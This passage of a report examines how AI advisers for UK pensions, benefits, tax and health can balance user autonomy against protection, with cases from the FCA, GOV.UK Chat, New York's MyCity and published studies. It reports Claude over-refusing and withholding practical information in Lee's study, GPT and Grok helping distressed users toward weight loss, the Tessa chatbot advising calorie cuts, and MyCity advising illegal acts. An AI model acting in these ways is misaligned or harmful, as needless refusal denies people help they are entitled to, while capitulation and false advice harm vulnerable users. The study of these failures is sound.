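If the stall has only a 30% chance of succeeding, it will lose £500 on average. A user who thinks the chance is 50% needs to know this before deciding. The adviser should then ask again whether the user wants to go ahead, because some people still will.

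Those people aren't necessarily making a mistake. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines a patient who must either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The average loss from the gamble is 1.8 years, slightly less than two, but a patient who dreads losing 18 years could reasonably refuse it.

Thoma describes several theories that allow for such differences. One of them, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, starts from the worst result and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r that depends on the chance of getting it. For someone who values every pound equally, the stall is worth:

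−£2,000 + r(0.5) × £5,000

A person who is neutral about risk uses the chance of success as the weight, which makes the stall worth £500. A cautious person might square the chance, which gives a weight of 0.25 and a value of −£750. A bold person might take the square root, about 0.71, and value the stall at roughly £1,536. If the chance of success were only 30%, the bold person would still value the stall at about £739, so correcting their belief about the odds won't change their decision. The adviser has no other fact to offer.

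Whether someone can bear the loss depends on what else they have. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's savings does them the same amount of good. On that assumption, someone with savings of w should back the stall only if (w + 3,000) × (w − 2,000) is more than w², which means savings of more than £6,000. A user with £40,000 should accept and a user with £2,500 should refuse, even if they feel the same about risk. But the user with £2,500 should accept a quarter share, with a possible gain of £750 or loss of £500, and an adviser that only warned them against the stall would miss this option.

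The FCA's *Consumer redress scheme for unsuitable advice* (2022), a consultation about transfers out of the British Steel pension scheme, also separates these questions. Its checklist for reviewing old advice has one entry for whether the client had the necessary attitude to risk, another for whether they could understand the risks, and several for whether they could bear them, so a client could pass one test and fail the others.

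A better explanation may not help someone whose capacity is impaired by delirium or a manic episode. They may need time, treatment or another person's help before they can decide.

### Whose attitude to risk the adviser should take

Designers of an adviser that recommends or acts must choose whether it copies each user's attitude to risk or applies the same one to everybody. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem, because the software stands in for somebody and it's often unclear for whom. If it stands in for the user, it should be as cautious or as bold as the user, but if it stands in for the designers or a regulator, it should do whatever works best over all the decisions it will make.

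These can conflict even when nobody disputes the facts. Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would save the one, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But for someone setting a rule for 100 such emergencies, always playing safe seems unreasonable. It would save 100 people, while always taking the chance would save about 150, with less than a 0.5% risk of saving fewer than 100.

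The market stall works in the same way. Each user ends up £2,500 above or below the £500 average, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is £2,500. If 1,000 users each back a different stall and the results are independent, the standard deviation of their average result is much smaller:

£2,500 ÷ √1,000 ≈ £79

The average gain has a 95% chance of falling between about £345 and £655. The group would lose money overall only if fewer than 400 stalls succeeded, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. A designer who looks at these totals has good reason to recommend the stall to everyone.

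But about 500 of the users would lose £2,000 each, and nobody would receive the £500 average. If all 1,000 agreed to share their gains and losses, each would end up with roughly £500 and hardly anyone would refuse. An adviser that only recommends the stall doesn't arrange this, so a user with £2,500 in savings may reasonably refuse what the designer favours. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) argued that making a risky choice for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. For example, recommending the stall to all 1,000 users would leave about 500 of them £3,000 better off and the others £2,000 worse off.

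The designer's argument also depends on users' results being independent, as Thoma assumes in these examples, but pension investments rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two users' results were 0.2, the standard deviation of the average would be about £1,120, not £79. The designer would then face a good deal of the user's uncertainty and have less reason to ignore it.

Thoma thinks either answer creates a serious problem. If designers make the software as cautious as its users, they will knowingly build something that does worse overall, which in the rescue case means more deaths. Designers who aim for the best overall results instead take over decisions that people used to make for themselves, and users must live with choices they would have rejected. Sharing responsibility between designers and users doesn't resolve this, because the software still needs one rule for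 each decision.

For decisions about a user's own money or body, a public-interest adviser should adopt the user's attitude to risk. Thoma sees liberal neutrality as a promising argument for this, since reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept. She also suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger when the person would ordinarily make the choice themselves. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes proxy agents, which copy their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes to risk are set or limited by their developers.

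The designer's view is better suited to safeguards that place only a small burden on each user. Suppose one in 500 large pension withdrawals is a scam, the average victim loses £20,000, and three questions would stop a quarter of these scams. The questions would take each user two minutes and save an average of £10 per user. Most users would gain nothing from answering, but unlike the stall, the safeguard wouldn't cost half of them £2,000.

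A user's attitude to risk is hard to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones and that different measures of risk attitudes give inconsistent results. An adviser would probably learn more by asking about the decision itself, for example, "What would you do next month if the £2,000 had gone?" If the adviser must act without knowing the user's attitude, Thoma finds it attractive to use the most cautious reasonable one.

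### A ladder of replies

Between helping at once and refusing to help, an adviser can respond in several ways, each more intrusive than the last:

| Reply | What the adviser does | For the 58-year-old withdrawing the whole £40,000 pot |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Gives the information or carries out the request | Explains the tax and how to get the form |
| Warn | States the main risk once | Adds that the money may have to last 30 years |
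| Check understanding | Asks the user to explain the result | "How much do you expect to reach your bank account?" |
| Add friction | Adds a delay, question or extra step | Asks who suggested the withdrawal before opening the form |
| Refer to a person | Offers a call or transfer to trained staff | Connects the user to a pensions guider |
| Decline | Refuses to help with this act and explains why | Won't fill in a form that would send the money to a suspected fraudster |

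Irreversibility is one reason for an adviser to intervene more strongly. Someone who leaves their pension pot invested can change their mind next week, while someone who buys an annuity generally can't. The size of the loss also matters, relative to what the person has and who depends on them. When a loss would be both large and permanent, the adviser should check that the user understands it and might suggest waiting a day before deciding, but the prospect of such a loss isn't enough to justify refusing to help.

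Signs of coercion or crisis can justify referring the user straight to a person. A user might mention that someone on the phone is telling them what to type, or say that they want their affairs in order because they won't be here at Christmas. A routine answer about tax bands would be inappropriate in either case. In the second, the adviser should ask directly about suicide and offer an immediate route to crisis help.

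Users can accept risks only on their own behalf, so harm to others can justify declining to help even a well-informed adult who is under no pressure. When no one else is at risk, the adviser should decline only if it has good evidence that the user isn't acting freely or doesn't know what they are doing, as with the suspected fraudster.

If users understand the risk, can bear the loss, decide freely and harm nobody else, the adviser should do no more than warn them, however foolish the plan looks.

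The law already has a similar arrangement for pension transfers. Since November 2021, trustees who find an "amber flag", such as overseas investments, can require the member to attend a safeguarding appointment with MoneyHelper. If they find a "red flag", such as pressure to transfer quickly, they can refuse the transfer.

Responses between complying and refusing are useful because warning signs are often wrong. Suppose 10,000 people ask to make a large withdrawal and 20 of them are victims of a scam. A detector that catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 18 victims and 499 other people, so about 97% of the flagged requests will be legitimate. Refusing them all would be unreasonable, but asking each person "Who suggested this withdrawal?" would be a small imposition.

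### The client who rejects the advice

The FCA's *COBS 9.5A Additional guidance for firms with insistent clients* (2018) defines an insistent client as someone who receives a personal recommendation from a financial advice firm, decides to do something different and wants the firm to arrange it. The firm may agree, but it should explain that it doesn't recommend the transaction, why not, and what the risks are. The client should then acknowledge, in their own words where possible, that they are acting against the recommendation.

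The procedure lets firms warn clients, check their understanding and then respect their decision, but firms can abuse it. The FCA's *Pension reforms and insistent clients* describes a "papering exercise" in which firms recorded clients as insistent although this didn't reflect what had happened. In other cases, unclear advice had led to too many insistent clients. In one FCA project on pension transfers, 59% of the cases involved insistent clients, and 74% had failings in what the firm disclosed.

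When the British Steel Pension Scheme restructured in 2017, thousands of members had to make a risky choice. About 7,700 took advice and transferred out, giving up a guaranteed income for investments whose value could fall. The Financial Conduct Authority's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) estimates that 46% of the advice was unsuitable.

Figures from firms and the FCA suggest that roughly nine in ten members or more transferred on an adviser's recommendation, or at least without being advised against it. Firms told the FCA that 154 of 4,632 transfers (3.3%) involved insistent clients, who transfer against advice. The FCA's own file reviews found a higher share, 38 of 367 (10.4%), concentrated in particular firms. Neither figure is precise. Some advisers earned a fee only if they recommended a transfer. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who reviews complaints about the FCA,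 criticised it for allowing this conflict of interest and for failing to protect members from foreseeable harm. The FCA disagreed with that finding.

The FCA left insistent clients out of its compensation scheme because there was insufficient evidence of harm to them. But the final version of the FCA's *Consumer redress scheme for unsuitable advice* reports that a few respondents to the consultation raised concerns that firms had labelled people insistent to avoid liability. A signed statement that a client is insistent therefore isn't proof that they understood and rejected the advice.

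The outcome of a pension transfer doesn't prove that the advice was good or bad. The FCA estimates that 1,744 former members received unsuitable advice but were no worse off financially. One reason is that guaranteed incomes later became cheaper to buy. These members' advisers had still recommended a risk that didn't suit them. An operator should likewise judge its AI adviser's replies by the information available to it at the time, as well as by what happened afterwards.

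A user-directed service with permission to advise could have many insistent clients in the FCA's sense, but a service that gives only guidance can't have any, because it makes no recommendation for them to reject. Suppose a 52-year-old steelworker wants to give up a guaranteed pension of £10,000 a year because he thinks he will lose it all if his employer fails. The adviser should explain that if an employer becomes insolvent, the Pension Protection Fund normally pays people below their scheme's pension age about 90% of what they had built up.

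If he still wants to transfer, the adviser should ask what the money is for. The FCA does not count a wish to take cash as an objective. One example of good practice in the FCA's *Insistent clients* is an adviser who asked why the client needed cash and, where debt was the reason, helped them make an appointment with Citizens Advice. The steelworker might instead be seriously ill and want to leave a lump sum to his children, in which case an income for life could be worth little to him.

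The law requires regulated advice before the transfer of a guaranteed pension worth more than £30,000, so most public services would have to refer him to a person anyway. A service that could handle the case itself should ask him to write the acknowledgement in his own words, because he could approve a chatbot's draft without reading it, and the acknowledgement would again be a formality.

### Giving savings away or leaving a change unreported

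Someone with £20,000 in savings might ask whether they should give their daughter £10,000 to get below the £16,000 limit for Universal Credit. The plan seems to work, because they could qualify with the remaining £10,000, although their monthly benefit would fall by £4.35 for every £250 above £6,000, or £69.60 in total.

However, the DWP can treat people as still having money they gave away to get Universal Credit. The claimant could then end up with neither the £10,000 nor the benefit. The claimant is mistaken about the odds, and the adviser should correct this before the transfer, because the daughter may spend the money and be unable to return it.

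The claimant's purpose matters. The rule doesn't apply to paying off a debt or to reasonable spending on goods and services, and a wedding present from someone who had no thought of claiming is different from a gift meant to get under the limit. The adviser should therefore explain the rule before asking about motives, especially if it keeps a record that the DWP might be able to obtain. It can help the claimant explain a gift truthfully, but it should refuse to invent a better reason.

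A claimant whose partner has moved in might ask what would happen if they didn't report it until the summer. They may be willing to risk getting caught, but other people's taxes pay for the benefit, so the adviser shouldn't consider only their willingness to take that risk. The adviser should explain which changes the claimant must report and how. If the DWP overpays them by £300 a month for six months, they will owe £1,800. Knowingly hiding the change can also be a crime. The adviser should decline to help them word a false answer.

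The adviser should keep helping with everything else. The claimant may not know whether a partner who stays three nights a week counts as living with them. They may also be afraid. If they say the partner would take the money or hurt them, the adviser should offer to put them in touch with a domestic abuse service and explain that the DWP can sometimes split a couple's payment. Treating the first question as a confession would probably end the conversation before the claimant explained any of this.

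### Refusing treatment

A capable adult can refuse medical treatment even if they will die without it. The refusal is informed only if they know what they are refusing and what the alternatives are. The leading British case on this is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015.

Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because she thought serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and that women who were told about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed wasn't in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

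The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but the court warned them not to use this narrow exception to stop patients from making choices the doctors disagree with.

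This duty falls on doctors, but a public health adviser could adopt the same standard. Suppose a woman has had an operation for bowel cancer, and her oncologist says that chemotherapy would reduce the chance of the cancer coming back from 30% to 22%. She asks the adviser how to tell the hospital she doesn't want chemotherapy. Of every 100 people like her, 70 would stay free of cancer without it, 22 would relapse even with it, and 8 would avoid a relapse because of it.

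If she thinks the surgeon has certainly removed all the cancer, the adviser should correct this. But she may know the figures and want to refuse because she plays the violin for a living and some bowel cancer drugs can leave lasting numbness in the fingers. This risk is material to her in the court's sense, even if most patients would accept it. The adviser could suggest she ask whether a different drug or a shorter course would carry less risk. It should also mention that chemotherapy works best when it starts within a couple of months of surgery, because refusal becomes harder to reverse after that. If she still wants to refuse, it should help her write to the hospital.

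In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects a person's right to make a decision that others consider unwise. Everyone must presume that an adult has capacity unless there is evidence otherwise, and an unwise decision alone isn't enough. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up or communicate a choice. Before concluding that someone lacks capacity, others must take all practicable steps to help them decide.

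Mental illness doesn't by itself remove a person's right to refuse treatment. In the 1994 case *Re C*, a patient with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. Doctors put his chance of surviving without the operation at 15%. He had delusions, including that he had been a great doctor, but he understood, believed and weighed the information about his leg. The court upheld his refusal, and he survived without the amputation.

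A chatbot can help with the practicable steps by using simpler words, repeating the figures or coming back to the question in the morning. It should not decide whether someone has capacity. If the woman can't say what chemotherapy is for after several attempts, or says that her surgeon planted the cancer, the chatbot should ask her permission to contact her cancer nurse. A professional can then assess her capacity and may find that she can make the decision.

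### Tessa and the importance of who is asking

Advice that suits most people can be dangerous for a few. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people worried about their eating. Researchers had written its original replies in advance. In a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

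In May 2023, users reported that Tessa was advising them to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weigh themselves weekly. The charity withdrew Tessa within days. The company that ran the software had added generative AI, which the charity said it hadn't known. The trial had therefore tested a different product from the one that gave this advice. The charity was also about to close its telephone helpline, so Tessa would have had fewer people to refer users to.

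Cutting 500 calories a day is ordinary advice for an overweight adult but could seriously harm someone with anorexia. Tessa's users had come to an eating disorders charity, so the chatbot's operators had reason for concern before any conversation began. A general health adviser wouldn't know this about its users and would need to ask why a person wanted to lose weight.

### How three models responded to a user in distress

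*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, July 2026) tested how models respond when the user does give such clues. Lee sent scripted conversations to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1. The user first said the day had been so hard that they had felt like they were dying, and then that people treated them as past their prime at 30. Finally, the user asked for one of three things they hoped would earn respect: a luxury item, a famous partner or a thinner body. The request about weight mentioned appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery.

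Lee ran each of the three scripts 100 times on each model, making 900 sessions. In at least 83 of every 100 sessions, the reply told the user that what they wanted wouldn't cure their distress. The models differed greatly in whether they helped the user get it anyway:

| Replies that helped with the request, out of 100 | Claude | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury item | 0 | 74 | 98 |
| Famous partner | 0 | 100 | 98 |
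| Weight loss | 0 | 100 | 100 |

GPT and Grok usually discouraged the user but also helped. For example, Grok told the user that their worth didn't depend on their relationship status, then recommended dating apps and places to meet famous people. Lee calls this adaptive capitulation when the model first agrees that the world has treated the user unfairly and uses this to justify helping. Unlike sycophancy, it involves telling the user that they are wrong about what will make them feel better, so a measure of agreement alone could miss it.

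GPT was also inconsistent. Given 100 identical requests for a luxury item, it both discouraged and helped the user in 60, only discouraged them in 26 and only helped in 14. A public service that behaved like this would treat people with the same problem differently by chance.

Claude's replies had faults despite its zeros. It said only that appetite suppressants and surgery carry risks and that the user should see a doctor, and it asked an average of four questions per reply about the luxury item. Lee thinks that withholding all practical information deprives users of their autonomy. Someone can be miserable and still want to lose weight for good reasons, and a user who gets only questions may go to a less careful chatbot. On the ladder of replies, Claude declined when it could have checked on the user's safety, explained the medical risks and given some ordinary health information.

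Lee proposes adding one brief cue that suggests another way of seeing the problem without disputing the request. If a user asks about weight, the adviser might first ask what they would like to be able to do when they feel healthier, and then answer their question. Lee hasn't tested whether this helps anyone.

The study's evidence is narrower than 900 sessions might suggest. Lee set the models to vary their replies as little as possible, so the sessions were closer to nine conversations repeated 100 times than to 900 separate ones. No real users took part, and none of the requests concerned pensions, debts or benefits. Lee also didn't test the same requests from a cheerful user, so GPT and Grok may have helped because they help almost everybody who asks about handbags, rather than because they gave in to someone vulnerable.

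A public body could fill this gap before launching its adviser. Testers could send the £40,000 withdrawal request in an ordinary tone, then after a sentence about a recent bereavement, then after a sentence about a caller who says the money isn't safe. The adviser should give the bereaved user the same information and perhaps offer them the chance to talk to someone. If the user mentions the caller, it should ask who is on the line and provide the withdrawal form only after they answer.

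## Trust, and how accurate public chatbots are

An adviser that asks "Who is on the line?" protects someone from a fraudster only if they trust it more than the caller. The caller has won their trust too, so trust alone doesn't show that someone is being well advised. People trust an adviser when they believe its answers and are willing to act on them. An adviser deserves that trust when its answers are right and it serves the people who use it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that institutions shouldn't simply aim for more trust, since people do best when they trust what is trustworthy and distrust the rest.

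Misplaced distrust is harmful too. A pensioner who doesn't believe a correct answer about Pension Credit, and so never applies, may lose thousands of pounds.

### What each design asks users to trust

Users of a neutral adviser mainly have to trust its accuracy. The tax figures must be right, and none of the six pension options can be missing. Users can check much of this against a web page or another source.

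Users of a paternalistic adviser also have to trust its judgement. If it urges the 58-year-old with the £40,000 pot to wait, they can look up the tax, but not whether the designers' idea of a good retirement suits them.

A user-directed adviser needs to be loyal as well as accurate. When it recommends withdrawing £23,530 to pay the roofer, the user trusts that it chose that figure for their sake, not to save the government money. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance: we can be betrayed by those we trust, but only disappointed by things we rely on. A wrong tax figure from a neutral service would disappoint the user, whereas advice that secretly protected a department's budget would betray them, and they would probably never find out.

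Existing public chatbots mostly give information and avoid recommendations, so tests of them have measured accuracy and provide much less evidence about judgement or loyalty.

### How GOV.UK Chat handles a question

GOV.UK Chat is the closest thing Britain has to a neutral public adviser run by AI. It answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government business inside the GOV.UK app. The team that builds it describes the engineering in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and a transparency record from October 2025, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, adds details. A question goes through roughly these steps:

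1. Software looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds any, it rejects the question and tells the user.
2. A language model acts as a router. It decides whether the message is a greeting, a request for advice or a question that government guidance can answer, and picks a type of response from a fixed set. A separate check blocks inappropriate questions.
3. A search finds relevant guidance. The service holds about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, divided at their headings into some 700,000 passages. It looks for passages close in meaning to the question, even if the wording differs, and favours current and authoritative types of page.
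4. One of Anthropic's Claude models writes an answer from those passages, with links to the pages. Its instructions tell it to ignore what it learned in training.
5. A language model checks the answer's tone and quality and looks for any advice that has slipped in. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

If the 58-year-old asks how the government taxes a pension lump sum, the router should send the question to the search. If they ask "Should I take it all now?", the router should classify this as a request for advice and offer another option. The last check matters because a model can give advice that nobody requested.

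When the guidance covers only part of a question, the service gives a partial answer and links to the nearest relevant page. This makes it more trustworthy than a chatbot that guesses the rest. The links also help, but the terms of use (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat*, 2025) make users responsible for checking the answers. Many people will turn to the chatbot because they found the guidance hard to follow, and these people are the least able to check an answer against that guidance.

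### What the pilots measured

GOV.UK Chat had two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the service now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

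Subject experts and automated tools, including language models used as judges, scored the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content. Many of the "inaccurate" answers covered only part of the question, so they may have contained nothing false.

If the 90% covers only the questions that the service answered, then out of every 100 questions within its scope:

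- about 79 get an accurate answer
- about 9 get an inaccurate one
- 12 get no answer

The 12 are much less dangerous than the 9, because people who get no answer know that they still need one. The risk also builds up over a long task. If someone needs five answers to complete a benefit claim, and each has an independent 90% chance of being accurate, the chance that all five are accurate is only 59%. Errors probably cluster in difficult topics, which would make simple claims safer than this and complicated ones riskier. Users can't tell from a single average for all topics which kind of question they are asking. The average also gives a mistake about renewing a driving licence the same weight as one that leads to somebody losing their home.

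In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the service useful and 64% were satisfied. But only 45 people responded, so chance alone could move the 73% by 13 points either way. User ratings are also a weak test of accuracy. Nearly 70% found the 2023 prototype useful, even though its builders thought it needed to become more accurate. In a separate study with 144 participants, satisfaction rose when the researchers simulated faster answers.

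The service became available in the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched officially on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and that the service performed as well as it had in the recent pilot. Demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

### LITRG's tax questions

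The 90% figure comes from the organisation that built the service. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British tax charity, asked the chatbot some common tax questions and published some of the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

It answered some questions well. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return, it correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, mentioned other reasons for having to file and explained how the tax authority, HMRC, collects tax from people who don't file.

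The chatbot wrongly answered that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax. It left out the rule that HMRC generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. For example, someone who pays 40% income tax might buy a flat to let for £150,000 and give it away when it is worth £250,000. After the £3,000 annual allowance, their taxable gain is £97,000. At 24% they owe £23,280, although they received nothing for the flat. The chatbot's answer would normally be right if the flat had always been their only home.

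LITRG also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to return their winter fuel payment, and the chatbot's answer began with "No". But HMRC takes back the payment from people whose total taxable income is above £35,000, and the question mentioned only a pension. Another £2,500 from a part-time job would take this person over the limit. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking total income and linked to the right guidance, but someone in a hurry may stop reading at the "No".

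LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below the official 90%, but its sample was much smaller and it gave no percentage. Both could be right, because a service can be 90% accurate overall and less accurate on tax. Since tax is also among the subjects people ask about most, the Government Digital Service should publish a separate accuracy figure for it.

### How a service that never advises can mislead

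GOV.UK Chat did not recommend anything when it answered the question about the house, so it broke no rule against giving advice. But a person who relied on its answer could go ahead with the gift and face a bill of £23,280.

Omissions mislead because of how people normally talk. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to say as much as the conversation requires. If a friend who knows about tax tells you that a gift to your sister is fine and mentions no conditions, you assume there are none that matter. People are likely to make the same assumption about an official chatbot's answer. A partial answer that looks complete strengthens the impression that nothing important is missing, but clearly labelling it as partial removes that impression.

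Clarifying questions can prevent some omissions. After the first pilot, the developers enabled GOV.UK Chat to ask for more detail when a question is ambiguous. But the question about the heating payment is clearly worded. It leaves out a fact that the user didn't know was relevant, so the chatbot has to use the rule to identify the missing fact and ask, "Do you have any other income?"

A ban on advice could make omissions more likely. A filter for advice might remove the fact that the 58-year-old could save £1,946 by splitting the withdrawal, because mentioning it sounds rather like a suggestion to wait until April. The service also relies on published guidance, so it can't mention a way of saving tax that the guidance doesn't describe. Testers should therefore check what the filters remove as well as what they let through.

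### What general-purpose models know about government rules

Many people put the same questions to ordinary chatbots. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 22,066 questions about UK government services, each with a reference answer. A language model wrote the questions and answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. It imitated how people ask for help on forums such as Reddit, and varied the supposed asker's age, education, income and part of the UK. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs.

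The researchers put about 7,355 of the questions to seven models and 500 to four more. They split each reply into separate claims, and a small language model judged whether the reference answer supported each one. The score combines two fractions:

- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the reply
- recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

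If a reply makes 10 claims, the reference answer has 10 facts, and it supports 8 of the claims, both fractions are 0.8 and so is the score. These are the results for six of the models when they saw no example answers:

| Model | Average score | Median score | Declined to answer | Claims beyond the number of reference facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
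| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

ChatGPT 5.2's typical reply was nearly perfect, but some replies were very bad and pulled its average much lower. Its average and spread are roughly what you would get if five replies in six scored 0.96 and the sixth scored 0. This is a problem for users, who get used to good answers and have no warning when one is bad.

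The models almost never declined to answer. GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of questions within its scope unanswered, though it was asked different questions and could search the guidance, while these models apparently answered without searching. GOV.UK Chat's builders have accepted that some users will get no answer in return for fewer wrong answers.

The scores look too generous. A reply with full recall and a score of 0.87 must have support for about 77% of its claims. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per reply than the reference answer had facts. If each fact could support only one claim, the average reference answer would have to contain about 57 facts, but it is only around 80 words long. Either the judging model accepted claims that the reference answer didn't contain, or many claims drew on the same fact. Recall also counts supported claims without checking that they cover every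 fact, so a reply can get full marks and still omit the rule about gifts. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to how uneven the models are than to how often they are right.

Some of the errors would have lost people money or caused them trouble. The Open Data Institute's summary of the research reports that Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. The same model gave a small charity the usual Self Assessment deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines what return it must file and when. Llama 3.1 8B said that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order.

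*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found similar faults using a different method. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, but several models applied one nation's rules to the whole UK, and some presented old information as current. A public service that searches guidance should make both mistakes less often, provided somebody keeps that guidance up to date.

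A chatbot must also notice when the user has a fact wrong. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT, on behalf of the consumer organisation Which?, how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. The real allowance for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led the user to break HMRC's rules. A user-directed adviser is particularly prone to this failure, because it should accept the user's aims while still correcting their errors.

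### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. It carried the city's name and used Microsoft's cloud platform. In 2024, journalists at two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it and found that its answers encouraged people to break the law. According to the chatbot, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

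New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, admitted that the city's AI chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). City staff improved some answers, seemed to narrow the range of questions it would answer, and added a warning not to treat its replies as legal or professional advice. Visitors later had to accept its limitations before using it.

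Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February.

The warning was no help to the people whom the wrong answers would have hurt most, such as a waiter who lost tips or a tenant whom a landlord turned away, because they had never seen the chatbot or agreed to its terms. Disclaimers can make users more careful, but other people are protected only if the answers are correct. The city also left journalists to test the chatbot's worst answers, and the chatbot did not close until almost two years after their first report.

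### When people use the models themselves

Accurate answers don't guarantee that people end up with accurate beliefs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios as if they were at home. One described a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed the right answers in advance.

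The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used their usual methods, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

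Information was lost in both directions between people and GPT-4o. Working alone, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. In conversation with people, this fell to 65.7%, often because they left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People's final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, so in about half of the cases where GPT-4o had mentioned one, they didn't use it.

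Across the three models, an average of 2.21 conditions came up per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 38.7% were right, so people were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

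Tests without real people did not predict these failures. Scores on medical exam questions had little to do with how well people did. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them. This suggests that invented users are not enough to test a pensions adviser, because scripted tests can reveal steering or a missing tax rule but not what a worried person leaves out of the question.

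All three models are now old, and current ones may be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out. A better model would also suggest fewer wrong conditions for people to choose from. But users would still have to answer its questions and act on the right part of the reply.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people in the UK who researched political topics with a chatbot learned as much as those who used a search engine. But the medical study is probably the closer comparison for a public adviser, because someone asking whether they qualify for a benefit has to describe their own circumstances, as a patient does, while someone learning about immigration policy does not.

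In a trial, the Behavioural Insights Team (2024) gave about 5,000 people questions about health and renting, which they could answer from a web page, and some also had a chatbot. Those who used the chatbot scored higher, but people with access to it scored lower overall than those without. If the researchers had looked only at users, as the GOV.UK Chat surveys did, the chatbot would have appeared to help.

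### Who trusts chatbots with money

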